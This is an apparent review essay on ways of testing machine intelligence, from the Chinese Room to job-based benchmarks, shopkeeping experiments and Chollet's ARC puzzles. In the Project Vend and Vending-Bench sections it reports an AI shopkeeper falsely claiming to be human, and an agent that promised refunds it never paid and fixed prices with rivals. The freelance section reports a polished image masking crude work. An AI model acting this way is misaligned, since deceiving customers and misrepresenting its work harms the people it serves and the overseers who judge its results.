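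The same arithmetic applies to the game. A judge who chooses among four signals twice a second sends four bits a second, so the same sphere could hold a complete table for about 23 seconds of play. A one-gigabyte program could hold one for about eight seconds. An experimenter who knows a program's size can therefore work out how long a test must be to rule out a complete table. A table for a full minute would also have to answer within half a second, so every entry would have to be within 75,000 kilometres of the agent. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that radius holds about 10⁴² bits, far short of the 10⁷² entries needed.

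Block had already considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He estimated that an hour's conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and that an imaginary counterexample is enough for that. He was right, but a judge wants to know what a real agent's behaviour is evidence of, and imaginary machines matter much less to that question. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing in a similar way, on the grounds that he claimed only that a machine that did well in his game would in fact be thinking.

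### Short and narrow tests

Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge may bring up anything. In most tests of action the judge has far fewer options, so a much smaller lookup table might be enough to pass.

In a shooting game, for example, a player's next move may depend mostly on the last few seconds. An agent that responds only to the judge's last ten signals needs a table of 4¹⁰ entries, or about a million, which would fit on any phone, however long the match lasts. A judge can defeat this agent only by making earlier events matter. John Wiese did this in the first BotPrize with an escape trick that only the human players learned to counter.

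Judges also tend to choose similar tests. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, and visitors to the characters in "React to This" tended to wave, poke or pull faces. Programmers can prepare for these common approaches, and the agent may pass if no judge tries the others. Block thought that a machine with a modest store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as many people, because people in a long test misread questions, get bored and ramble.

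Repeating a test exactly is a good way to detect a lookup table. McDermott points out that Block's argument requires judges who cannot compare notes, because they might notice that the machine gave the same answers to the same questions. In a game, the judge could restart the match and make the same moves again. A person would respond a little differently the second time, but a table with one entry for each history would give the same responses. The programmers could store several responses to each history, but that would require a larger table.

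Ruling out a lookup table shows that an agent has some compact way of producing good responses to situations nobody prepared it for. This is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, but, as Shieber acknowledges, it does not prove that the agent is intelligent. The evidence also covers only the kinds of situation the judge could create. An agent that plays well in many varied chess games has a general ability to play chess, but the games are no evidence that it could do anything else.

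### The Chinese Room

Searle's Chinese Room is a more radical objection because it applies to any program, however compact or sophisticated. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to Yale researchers whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", although the story doesn't say. Supporters claimed that the program literally understood the story.

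In the thought experiment, Searle sits in a locked room and follows rules in English for matching Chinese symbols he cannot read. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

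The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Turing's 1948 paper machine was much like the Chinese room, but for chess. Its operator could follow the instructions and write down a move without knowing that it was a move, or that chess existed. Someone who saw only the board might think the operator could play.

The most common answer, the "systems reply", is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Block, who thought his own lookup machine was mindless, was one of the first to press this reply. Searle responded by imagining that he had memorised all the rules and did the work in his head, so that he contained the entire system. He argued that he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". He added that if turning inputs into outputs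 were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

Several philosophers reply that if Searle memorised the program, there might be two minds in one head. David Cole points out that if people asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would not be Searle's. They would come from a different character with different memories, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not show that this character does not understand it either. Copeland similarly argues that when a person catches a cricket ball, parts of the brain solve the necessary equations, though the person knows nothing about them.

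These replies weaken Searle's argument by showing that something in the room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, but they don't show that anything does. Searle objected that the systems reply assumes the system understands because it gives the right answers, which is the point in dispute.

### Giving the program a body

According to the "robot reply", a program shut in a room would not understand Chinese, but a program with a body could. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one, as a child does. Harnad reasoned similarly when he called for a test that includes everything people can do in the world.

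Searle answered that the robot reply abandons the original claim, since it admits that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He also thought that adding a body would make no difference. He imagined himself in the room again, but with some of the Chinese symbols coming from the robot's camera and some of those he sends out moving its limbs. He doesn't know this, so he follows the same rules as before and understands no more than he did.

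Harnad resists this by objecting that Searle in the room is not doing everything the robot does. Another reply is that meaning depends partly on how symbols are connected to the world. On this view, the symbol for "hamburger" could get its meaning from its link, through the camera and the arms, to actual hamburgers, regardless of what the man in the room knows. As with the systems reply, the dispute is about whether Searle is looking for understanding in the right place.

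Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, as long as people knew nothing more about it. But he thought they should give up the belief once they learned that it was only following a program. The builders of a bot already know that it follows a program, so on Searle's view no test of behaviour, however long and varied, could show them that it understands anything. If intelligence requires understanding, anyone who accepts his argument will therefore count every program that passes as a false positive.

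Searle allowed that Martians might have minds despite being made of different stuff, and compared this to asking whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. But he did not say which properties of the brain matter, so an experimenter would not know what to measure in a machine.

### Comparing the machine with a brain

The neuroscientists Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that matching behaviour is not enough, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Their NeuroAI (neuroscience and AI) Turing Test also requires a model's internal activity to match a brain's. In Harnad's terms, this adds part of level T4 to the behavioural test.

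No two brains respond identically, so a model passes the test if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Researchers might show the same pictures to several monkeys, record their brain activity, and measure how well one monkey's activity predicts another's. Then they show the pictures to the model and measure how well its internal activity predicts each monkey's. If one monkey's activity predicts another's with a correlation of 0.8, after correction for recording noise, a model at 0.79 would probably pass and one at 0.5 would probably fail. Feather and colleagues let researchers choose the similarity measure, so a model can pass on one measure and fail on another.

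Models reportedly come close to matching some parts of the brain. In an area of the macaque brain that helps to recognise objects, and in the visual cortex of mice, models match an animal's brain responses about 90% as well as another animal's responses do. They also do well in a region that rats and mice use for navigation. But they fall far short in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, they have not matched the brain's responses to sound or language, and no model has passed for a whole brain.

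Formally, a model passes if a statistical test finds no reliable difference between the brain-to-brain distances and the model-to-brain distances, and if the model-to-brain distances are not systematically larger. As in conversational tests, failing to find a difference is weak evidence when there is little data. With two animals there are at most two distances of each kind, too few for a test that compares their ranks to find a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Passing would then depend entirely on whether the model-to-brain distances were systematically larger. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make their test too lenient, and recommend recording more neurons and showing the animals more stimuli.

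Block's lookup machine would almost certainly fail this test, since searching a list produces nothing like the activity of a brain. In principle, the programmers could also store a brain recording for every history and have the machine play it back alongside the reply. This would satisfy the definition, which requires the right activity and the right behaviour but not that one cause the other. Such a table would be even less feasible to build than Block's.

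Passing would not satisfy Searle, who considered a program that simulates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system would give the right answers, but Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The NeuroAI test does not require understanding in his sense. *BI 209 Aran Nayebi*, a Brain Inspired podcast episode with one of the four researchers, describes the "internal representations" that the model must match as patterns of activity across a network, not the mental representations that philosophers discuss.

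The main objection to the NeuroAI test is that it fails any intelligence built differently from ours. Block made this point in 1981 with another story about Martians. They behave just like people, trade with us and contribute to our journals, but psychologists discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. Block thought that denying their intelligence for this reason would be "crude human chauvinism". The Martians would pass a conversational test but fail the NeuroAI test. Feather and colleagues also note that a model with superhuman abilities would not usually count as brain-like, because its behaviour would be distinguishable from a human's.

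This objection doesn't undermine the NeuroAI test as a test of how well a system models the brain, because a Martian's mind would be a poor model of a human one. Feather and colleagues call the brain a reference point and accept that machines may surpass it. But they also warn that AI which ignores their standard may be "detached from any principled scientific notion of intelligence". This goes too far, because even if the brain is the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, that does not make its patterns of activity necessary for intelligence.

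Block wanted to rule out only one kind of process, the retrieval of stored replies. He did not require intelligent agents to share any particular process. An experimenter can apply this to a bot by checking its code for recordings of people and for a connection to a hidden operator. Neither check requires knowing how brains work, and an agent of unfamiliar design could pass both.

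## Should agents be judged by the work they get done?

Several researchers have proposed judging machines by giving them a job and looking at the result, much as people judge a plumber by the repair and seldom ask how the plumber thinks. In such a performance test, an agent has no reason to hide its strengths and isn't penalized for working in an unfamiliar way. These researchers disagree about whether the result would show intelligence.

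### Jobs and kitchens

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample of jobs included receptionist, computer programmer, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of them, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length (the institute is an American non-profit, unconnected with the British review of trading called Foresight).

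Nilsson meant his employment test as a test of intelligence. In a set of lecture slides, he put it next to Turing's under the question of how anyone would know whether a computer is intelligent. Unlike Turing's test, it gives partial credit. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, judged tests partly by whether they help AI researchers make progress, and a score that can rise gradually is more helpful than a pass-or-fail result.

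The weakness of Nilsson's fraction is that a thousand separate programs, each good at one job, would raise it as much as one program that could learn any of those jobs. It therefore measures what the whole industry can do, and a machine can raise it without being intelligent. Nilsson's list of jobs includes dishwasher, which machines had largely taken over long before 2005.

Nobody is close to measuring the fraction either. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that sells AI training and testing, matched 29 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) against an official list of American occupations. It counted only public benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had a task with at least five test problems, including 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

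The "coffee test" judges a robot on a single chore. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever be able to "walk into an unfamiliar house" and make coffee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the test to that remark. The Foresight Institute points out that a housekeeper already has to be able to do this chore, so the employment test includes it.

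Wozniak's coffee test is hard because the kitchen is unfamiliar. A coffee machine can already make coffee in one known kitchen, but Wozniak's robot has to find the kitchen, search the cupboards for cups, and work out what each button does on an appliance it hasn't seen before.

### A million dollars and a month's trial

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed what he called the Modern Turing Test, in which an AI would be given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign documents. In July 2023, Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away.

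Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an "Economic Turing Test" in a 2025 interview. A manager takes on a worker in a particular job for a month or so, then decides whether to keep them. If the manager wants to keep a worker who turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Mann suggested repeating this across many jobs and weighting each by the money it pays. He would call AI transformative once agents passed for half of the weighted total. This measure is close to Nilsson's fraction, with a threshold added.

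Of these four tests, only Mann's has a judge who does not know whether the worker is a machine. The other three need somebody to check the coffee, the work or the bank balance, and the checker may know from the start. (Fan's Physical Turing Test also has a judge who does not know, but that judge sees only the finished housework.)

Mann's secrecy protects the machine from a manager who would reject any program on principle, or praise mediocre work because a program had done it. It also brings back a problem of imitation tests, because the agent would have to slow down to avoid detection. A worker who answers every email within two seconds, at any hour, is obviously a program. If the manager knew the truth, the agent could work at full speed and the manager could still decide whether the work was worth paying for, but the protection against prejudice would be lost.

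Mann's test also covers more than the work itself. Managers keep people who take criticism well and ask sensible questions, and a month is long enough to notice both. But the test can't be used for many of Nilsson's jobs, because the manager would see at once that a roofer's helper was a robot.

### An AI shopkeeper

The closest thing so far to Suleyman's test is an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and prices, searched the web for suppliers, and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and secretly played the wholesaler.

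Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused its steepest loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. When one pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense if they were 99% of its customers, it agreed and announced the end of the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

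For two days Claudius also insisted that it was a person. It claimed to have signed a contract at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. This behavior might have won it votes in an imitation test, but it baffled the shop's customers. Anthropic does not know what caused it.

One great merit of Project Vend as a test was that its customers knew they were dealing with an AI and tried to exploit it, just as the students in Cartlidge and Cliff's markets exploited a bug they found in the trading programs. A simulated customer would probably not have thought to ask for a tungsten cube.

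It is less clear how much the losses reflect the model's intelligence. Anthropic suspects that Claude gave way on prices because its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant, and that clearer instructions and better business software would fix many of the mistakes. This proved partly right. In a second phase, which the company wrote up in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with a system for tracking customers and a rule to check costs before quoting a price, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Claudius was still easy to persuade. When *The Wall Street Journal* put a version in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

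Before the real shop, Andon Labs built a simulated one, Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500, pays a daily fee and tries to finish with as much as it can. A simulation allows the same test to be run many times, which matters because results can vary widely between runs. In the original 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while a person finished with $844 in one attempt. But the model's worst run lost money, ending at $476, and an experimenter who had seen only that run would have ranked the model below the person.

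Scores have since risen a good deal. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a revised version, which simulates a whole year, with about $8,000. Andon Labs found that it reached that balance partly by promising customers refunds it never paid and by fixing prices with rival machines. Judged by its bank balance, the agent succeeded, but Mann's manager might disagree after learning how it made the money.

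### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a much wider range of work in *Remote Labor Index*. They hired 358 experienced freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought examples of their past jobs. After discarding some of these and adding others from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement, drawing a floor plan or analysing data. Each includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and $632.60.

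An agent gets the brief and the files and must do the whole project by itself. Human reviewers then open its files, look for flaws and compare the work with the freelancer's. They score it 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work did, and 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Reviewers know which work is the freelancer's, so the test measures only performance.

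| Agent | Projects done acceptably (of 240) | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The top three rows show the first results, from October 2025, and the bottom three show results from July 2026. Between those dates, the best rate rose more than sixfold. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's rate is four to five percentage points either way, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real.

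Only part of the rise comes from better models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the first round. This is a fair way to find out what a model can do, but it means the comparison with 2025 is between whole set-ups, not just models.

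Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 46% of the failures in the early rounds involved poor quality, such as childish drawings, and more than a third involved unfinished work, such as videos that stopped short. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data collection.

Three reviewers judged each piece of work, and they agreed about 94% of the time. That is less impressive when almost everything fails, because two reviewers who each passed a random 3% of projects without looking at them would also agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The agreement rate will be more informative as more projects pass.

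A good appearance can still mislead reviewers in a test like this. For one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A reviewer had to open the model to catch this. The Center for AI Safety also built a software reviewer and tuned it on older agents until its pass rate matched that of human reviewers. It then passed far too many projects from newer agents, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 6.3%. It still ranked the agents in roughly the right order, which Devlin and colleagues' networks had failed to do.

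Clients might also save less than the headline measures imply, even if the automation rate were high. One of the index's other measures, "autoflation", is the percentage by which the cost of a bundle of projects would fall if the agent replaced freelancers on every project it could complete for less. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 with freelancers, and an agent costing $20 a try succeeds only at the second. Autoflation is 18%, because the bundle now costs $820 instead of $1,000. But a client does not know in advance which project the agent will get right. One who tried it on all three would spend $860, plus the time needed to spot the two failures.

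The index leaves out work that needs conversations with the client, physical labour or months to evaluate, and it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to go with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. This problem is worse in OpenAI's GDPval, whose tasks are shorter and more carefully specified. According to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*, GDPval raters judged Claude Opus 4.1 at least as good as an experienced professional in about 47% of cases, at a time when no agent passed more than 2.5% of the freelance projects. Both figures can be right, since much of a freelancer's job is working out what a vague brief requires.

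### Robots and housework

Agents lag further behind in physical work. BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark of a thousand household activities in a realistic simulator, and by early 2026 the best system had fully completed only 12.4% of its test tasks. This is consistent with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as reported in Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). Counting only complete successes is harsh on a robot that puts away nine plates out of ten, but a householder would still have to deal with the tenth.

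Results from real robots looked better. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the Humanoid Olympic Games, a set of 15 household tasks in five events, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each event. The tasks, which he demonstrated himself, included opening a door, turning a sock inside out, spreading peanut butter and unlocking a door with a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

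For each task, people steered the robot by remote control, and the company trained its general robot model further on those recordings, mostly using less than nine hours of them per task. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. At that rate, a robot would complete five such chores in a row about 4% of the time. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to need about ten times as much data.

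Still, training on these tasks cannot fully explain the robot's success. A similar model that had never learned from robots completed none of the tasks after the company gave it the same recordings. The general model had evidently learned something about handling objects that carried over to peanut butter and keys. The result is therefore evidence of a fairly general ability to learn such chores, but much weaker evidence that the robot can already do chores nobody has trained it on.

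The robot failed the gold-medal laundry task, which was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, because its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve. This failure had nothing to do with ability, since a person whose hands were too wide for the sleeve would have failed too.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, graded robots on 14 tasks by how close they were to practical use.

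| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking warehouse items, underwater inspection |
| Pilot schemes | Delivering food, carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding simple laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish, watering plants, connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects |
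| Early research | Cooking simple meals, assembling flat-pack furniture |

Robots become less reliable as their surroundings become less predictable. Warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, because the owner can arrange the building around them. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded 95% of the time when folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. Nobody had shown a general-purpose robot making pasta or a salad, and the robot that cooks meat alongside professional chefs relies on them to cut the ingredients. Robots are mostly three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain think this matters little at home, where a robot can work while its owner is out.

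The main obstacle they identify is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places. Few demonstrations test it, though Physical Intelligence's robots have tidied bedrooms and folded laundry in homes that were not in their training data. Even for those two chores, handling an unfamiliar appliance remained an open problem. The coffee test largely requires that skill, so Wozniak's prediction looked doubtful but had not yet been proved wrong.

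A viewer also has to ask whether a person was controlling the robot. One company showed its humanoid watering plants, apparently under remote control. Another company, whose cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts for six months, said that people had taken over in many unusual cases. A robot that gets help with the hard parts may be good value for an office, but a test of the robot should show whether it can do those parts itself.

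### Luck, starting money and narrow machines

Profit is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose an agent in Suleyman's test ignores retail and makes only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average. If it reaches $1 million with probability p, its average final balance is at least p × $1,000,000, which cannot exceed the $100,000 it started with. So p is at most 10%, and an agent that stakes everything on long odds can get almost exactly that. The retail equivalent is to spend the whole $100,000 on one fashionable gadget. If 50 companies tried this and only the successful ones announced their results, the public might hear of five successes and mistake luck for skill. An agent that succeeded three times in a row would be much more convincing, because an agent making fair bets would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing that.

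Starting money also matters. A trader who makes 25% on each batch of stock and reinvests everything will pass $1 million after 11 batches if they start with $100,000, but will need 21 if they start with $10,000. The instruction to "make" $1 million is also ambiguous. If it refers to total sales rather than profit, the trader who starts with $100,000 gets there after only five batches. A small shop can be put out of business by one early mistake. Claudius was told in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

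It makes sense to compare an agent with a very simple one in the same position. In markets, comparison with zero-intelligence traders shows how much of the result needs no skill. The equivalent for Project Vend would be a program that restocks whatever sold last week and charges a third more than cost. Such a program would not have found the Dutch chocolate milk that Claudius tracked down for a customer, but it would have avoided selling tungsten at a loss.

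Another difficulty is that developers train for the tests they know about. After Holson published his list, a company collected recordings for each item on it. The best protection is for the judge to keep the problems secret, as Shieber recommended for conversation. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private. The coffee test is protected in the same way, because nobody knows which house the robot will visit.

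Keeping a test secret does not make it less narrow. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months, 99% of them acceptably. Its owner could fairly say it passed as a towel folder, but nobody would conclude that it was intelligent. Jobs that are hard for people can also be easy for machines, and vice versa. On the freelance projects, agents were no less likely to succeed at ones that had taken people longer. Current models can produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music. So a test of a single job shows little about how an agent would do at other jobs, even ones that look easier.

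Suleyman replies to such objections that his test was never about intelligence "as such". He wants to know whether an AI is "capable of making a meaningful impact in the world", and he coined the term "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that are. This is the right thing to measure for a government worried about unemployment or fraud, and it would not matter whether the AI made the money by a clever method. But his article begins by asking how people can know whether a machine is truly "intelligent", and his test does not answer that question. Turing also replaced one question with another in 1950, but he meant the new question to stay close to the original.

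Varied work is better evidence of intelligence than Suleyman's concession suggests. An agent that did most of Nilsson's jobs, including ones its developers had not prepared it for, would have to learn quickly, understand unclear instructions and recover from mistakes. The test would measure only results, but that would be an odd reason to deny that the agent was intelligent. Nilsson makes this argument, and it depends entirely on one agent doing all the jobs.

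### Testing people and AI together

All of these tests measure whether a machine can do the work alone, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks is the wrong goal. He calls the habit of building machines to match people the "Turing Trap", and in *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024) he argues that technologists, business leaders and policymakers all have incentives that encourage it. He bases his case on the claim that most of the rise in living standards came from inventing new goods and services rather than making the old ones more cheaply.

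In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do a task together. (Chess players use "centaur" for a human and a computer playing as a team.) They argue that such tests would steer developers towards tools that help people instead of replacing them. The tests would also measure directly whether people find an AI helpful and can understand what it is doing, which evaluators can only guess from testing the AI alone.

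The freelance projects show what this might add. Fable 5's ring design was much better than earlier agents', but the Center for AI Safety considered the crude rounded prongs holding the stone unprofessional, so the agent gets no credit for that project. A jeweller might have pointed out the prongs in a sentence, and the pair might have finished the job in a fraction of the usual time. In the July tests, a second AI acted as critic and evidently accepted the prongs.

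A proper test of this kind would need at least three groups: freelancers working alone, the AI working alone, and freelancers working with the AI. Without the first two, nobody could tell whether working together had helped, since one partner might have done everything. The experimenter would also need many freelancers, because some will use the AI much better than others. This makes the test slower and more expensive than one that a company can run overnight, which is probably a large part of why most benchmarks leave people out.

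A centaur evaluation is a poor test of how intelligent the AI is, because the result depends on both partners. It also cannot show whether a company could dismiss the freelancer, which requires testing the machine alone. But a person checks much of the work AI does now, including in the tests described here. Suleyman's entrepreneur needs someone to sign the contracts, and Claudius needed people to fill the fridge and correct its false claim to own a blazer.

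## Can intelligence be measured without imitating people?

People already do freelance projects and household chores, so tests built on them give no credit for abilities that people lack. Some researchers have proposed a more general test, which puts an agent in many unfamiliar environments and adds up its scores. The most general version does not involve people.

### Every environment a computer could run

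Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published that version in 2007. After collecting dozens of definitions of intelligence, they summed them up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a market. The environment takes in the agent's actions and sends back what the agent sees, along with a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that runs it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could run, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter called the total the agent's universal intelligence.

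No agent could come out ahead if all environments had equal weight, because for every environment that rewards turning left, another rewards turning right. Hernández-Orallo explains that if all possible problems are equally likely, no method beats any other on average. He adds that real problems are not equally likely, because physical laws and living creatures produce them, which makes patternless ones less likely.

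To see how the weighting works, suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist masters the simplest and scores zero in the others, while a generalist gets half marks in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.25** | **0.20** |

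The specialist scores higher, although most people would probably call the generalist more intelligent. The generalist would need to score about 0.62 in each of the three environments to overtake it. Specialising helps less in the full sum, which includes infinitely many other environments, but the weights still fall fast. An environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the rules of chess would take more than 1,000 bits in any ordinary programming language. Playing chess perfectly therefore adds almost nothing to an agent's total unless the same ability helps in simpler environments.

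The ranking also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If a different language gave the same three environments complexities of 5, 3 and 2 bits, the specialist's total would fall to 0.03 and the generalist's would stay at 0.20. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but this can be enough to reverse a ranking. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that the measure is "entirely subjective" for this reason.

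Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. The sum has infinitely many terms and, more fundamentally, K cannot be computed. To show that a program is the shortest one that runs an environment, someone would have to test every shorter program, and some of those run forever without producing anything. Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. A researcher who finds a short program therefore knows only that the environment's complexity is no greater than that program's length.

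### A test that can stop at any time

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a practical version in 2010. They measured complexity by adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, so a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20. A computer can calculate this because it can stop any program that has already run too long to beat the best one found.

They also left out environments in which one early mistake could prevent the agent from getting any later reward. They balanced the rewards so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average. Zero-intelligence traders provide the same kind of random baseline in a market.

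Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for people, animals and machines of any speed. Their test starts with very simple environments and short time limits, then moves to harder environments when the agent does well and easier ones when it does badly. The examiner can stop at any point and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test counts clock time, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't limit how long an agent can take between actions.

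"Comparing Humans and AI Agents" (2011) describes a trial of a simplified intelligence test, designed for any kind of agent, on people and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm from 1989 that learns from rewards. The people and the algorithm scored about the same, though a good measure of intelligence should have put the people far ahead. This was probably because the environments, a few linked cells with rewards moving between them, gave people no chance to use skills such as recognising objects or dealing with one another. The test was fair to every kind of agent, but it missed most of what makes human intelligence useful.

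### Skill and the ability to learn

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it through built-in knowledge or practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about chess, crediting Kasparov's defeat to the research team behind Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer.

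Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Roughly, his formula takes how different a task is from anything the system was prepared for and divides it by the knowledge and experience the system needed to master it. If two programs reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten matches and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Legg and Hutter's measure also favors quick learners, because they collect more reward, but it gives the highest score to an agent that knew the answers from the start.

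Chollet also rejects testing on every possible environment. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised for the problems people meet, and that a useful test should compare machines with people who start from the same basic knowledge. He limits this knowledge to things very young children grasp, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that some things pursue goals.

François Chollet built a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure intelligence without relying on imitation of people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Machines did badly until models that reason at length before answering arrived in late 2024. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in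 the annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% a year later.

Part of the rise in scores may come from practice. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains that a model can invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the ones that work. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 the puzzles as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the instructions had not mentioned the colours.

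### Games without instructions

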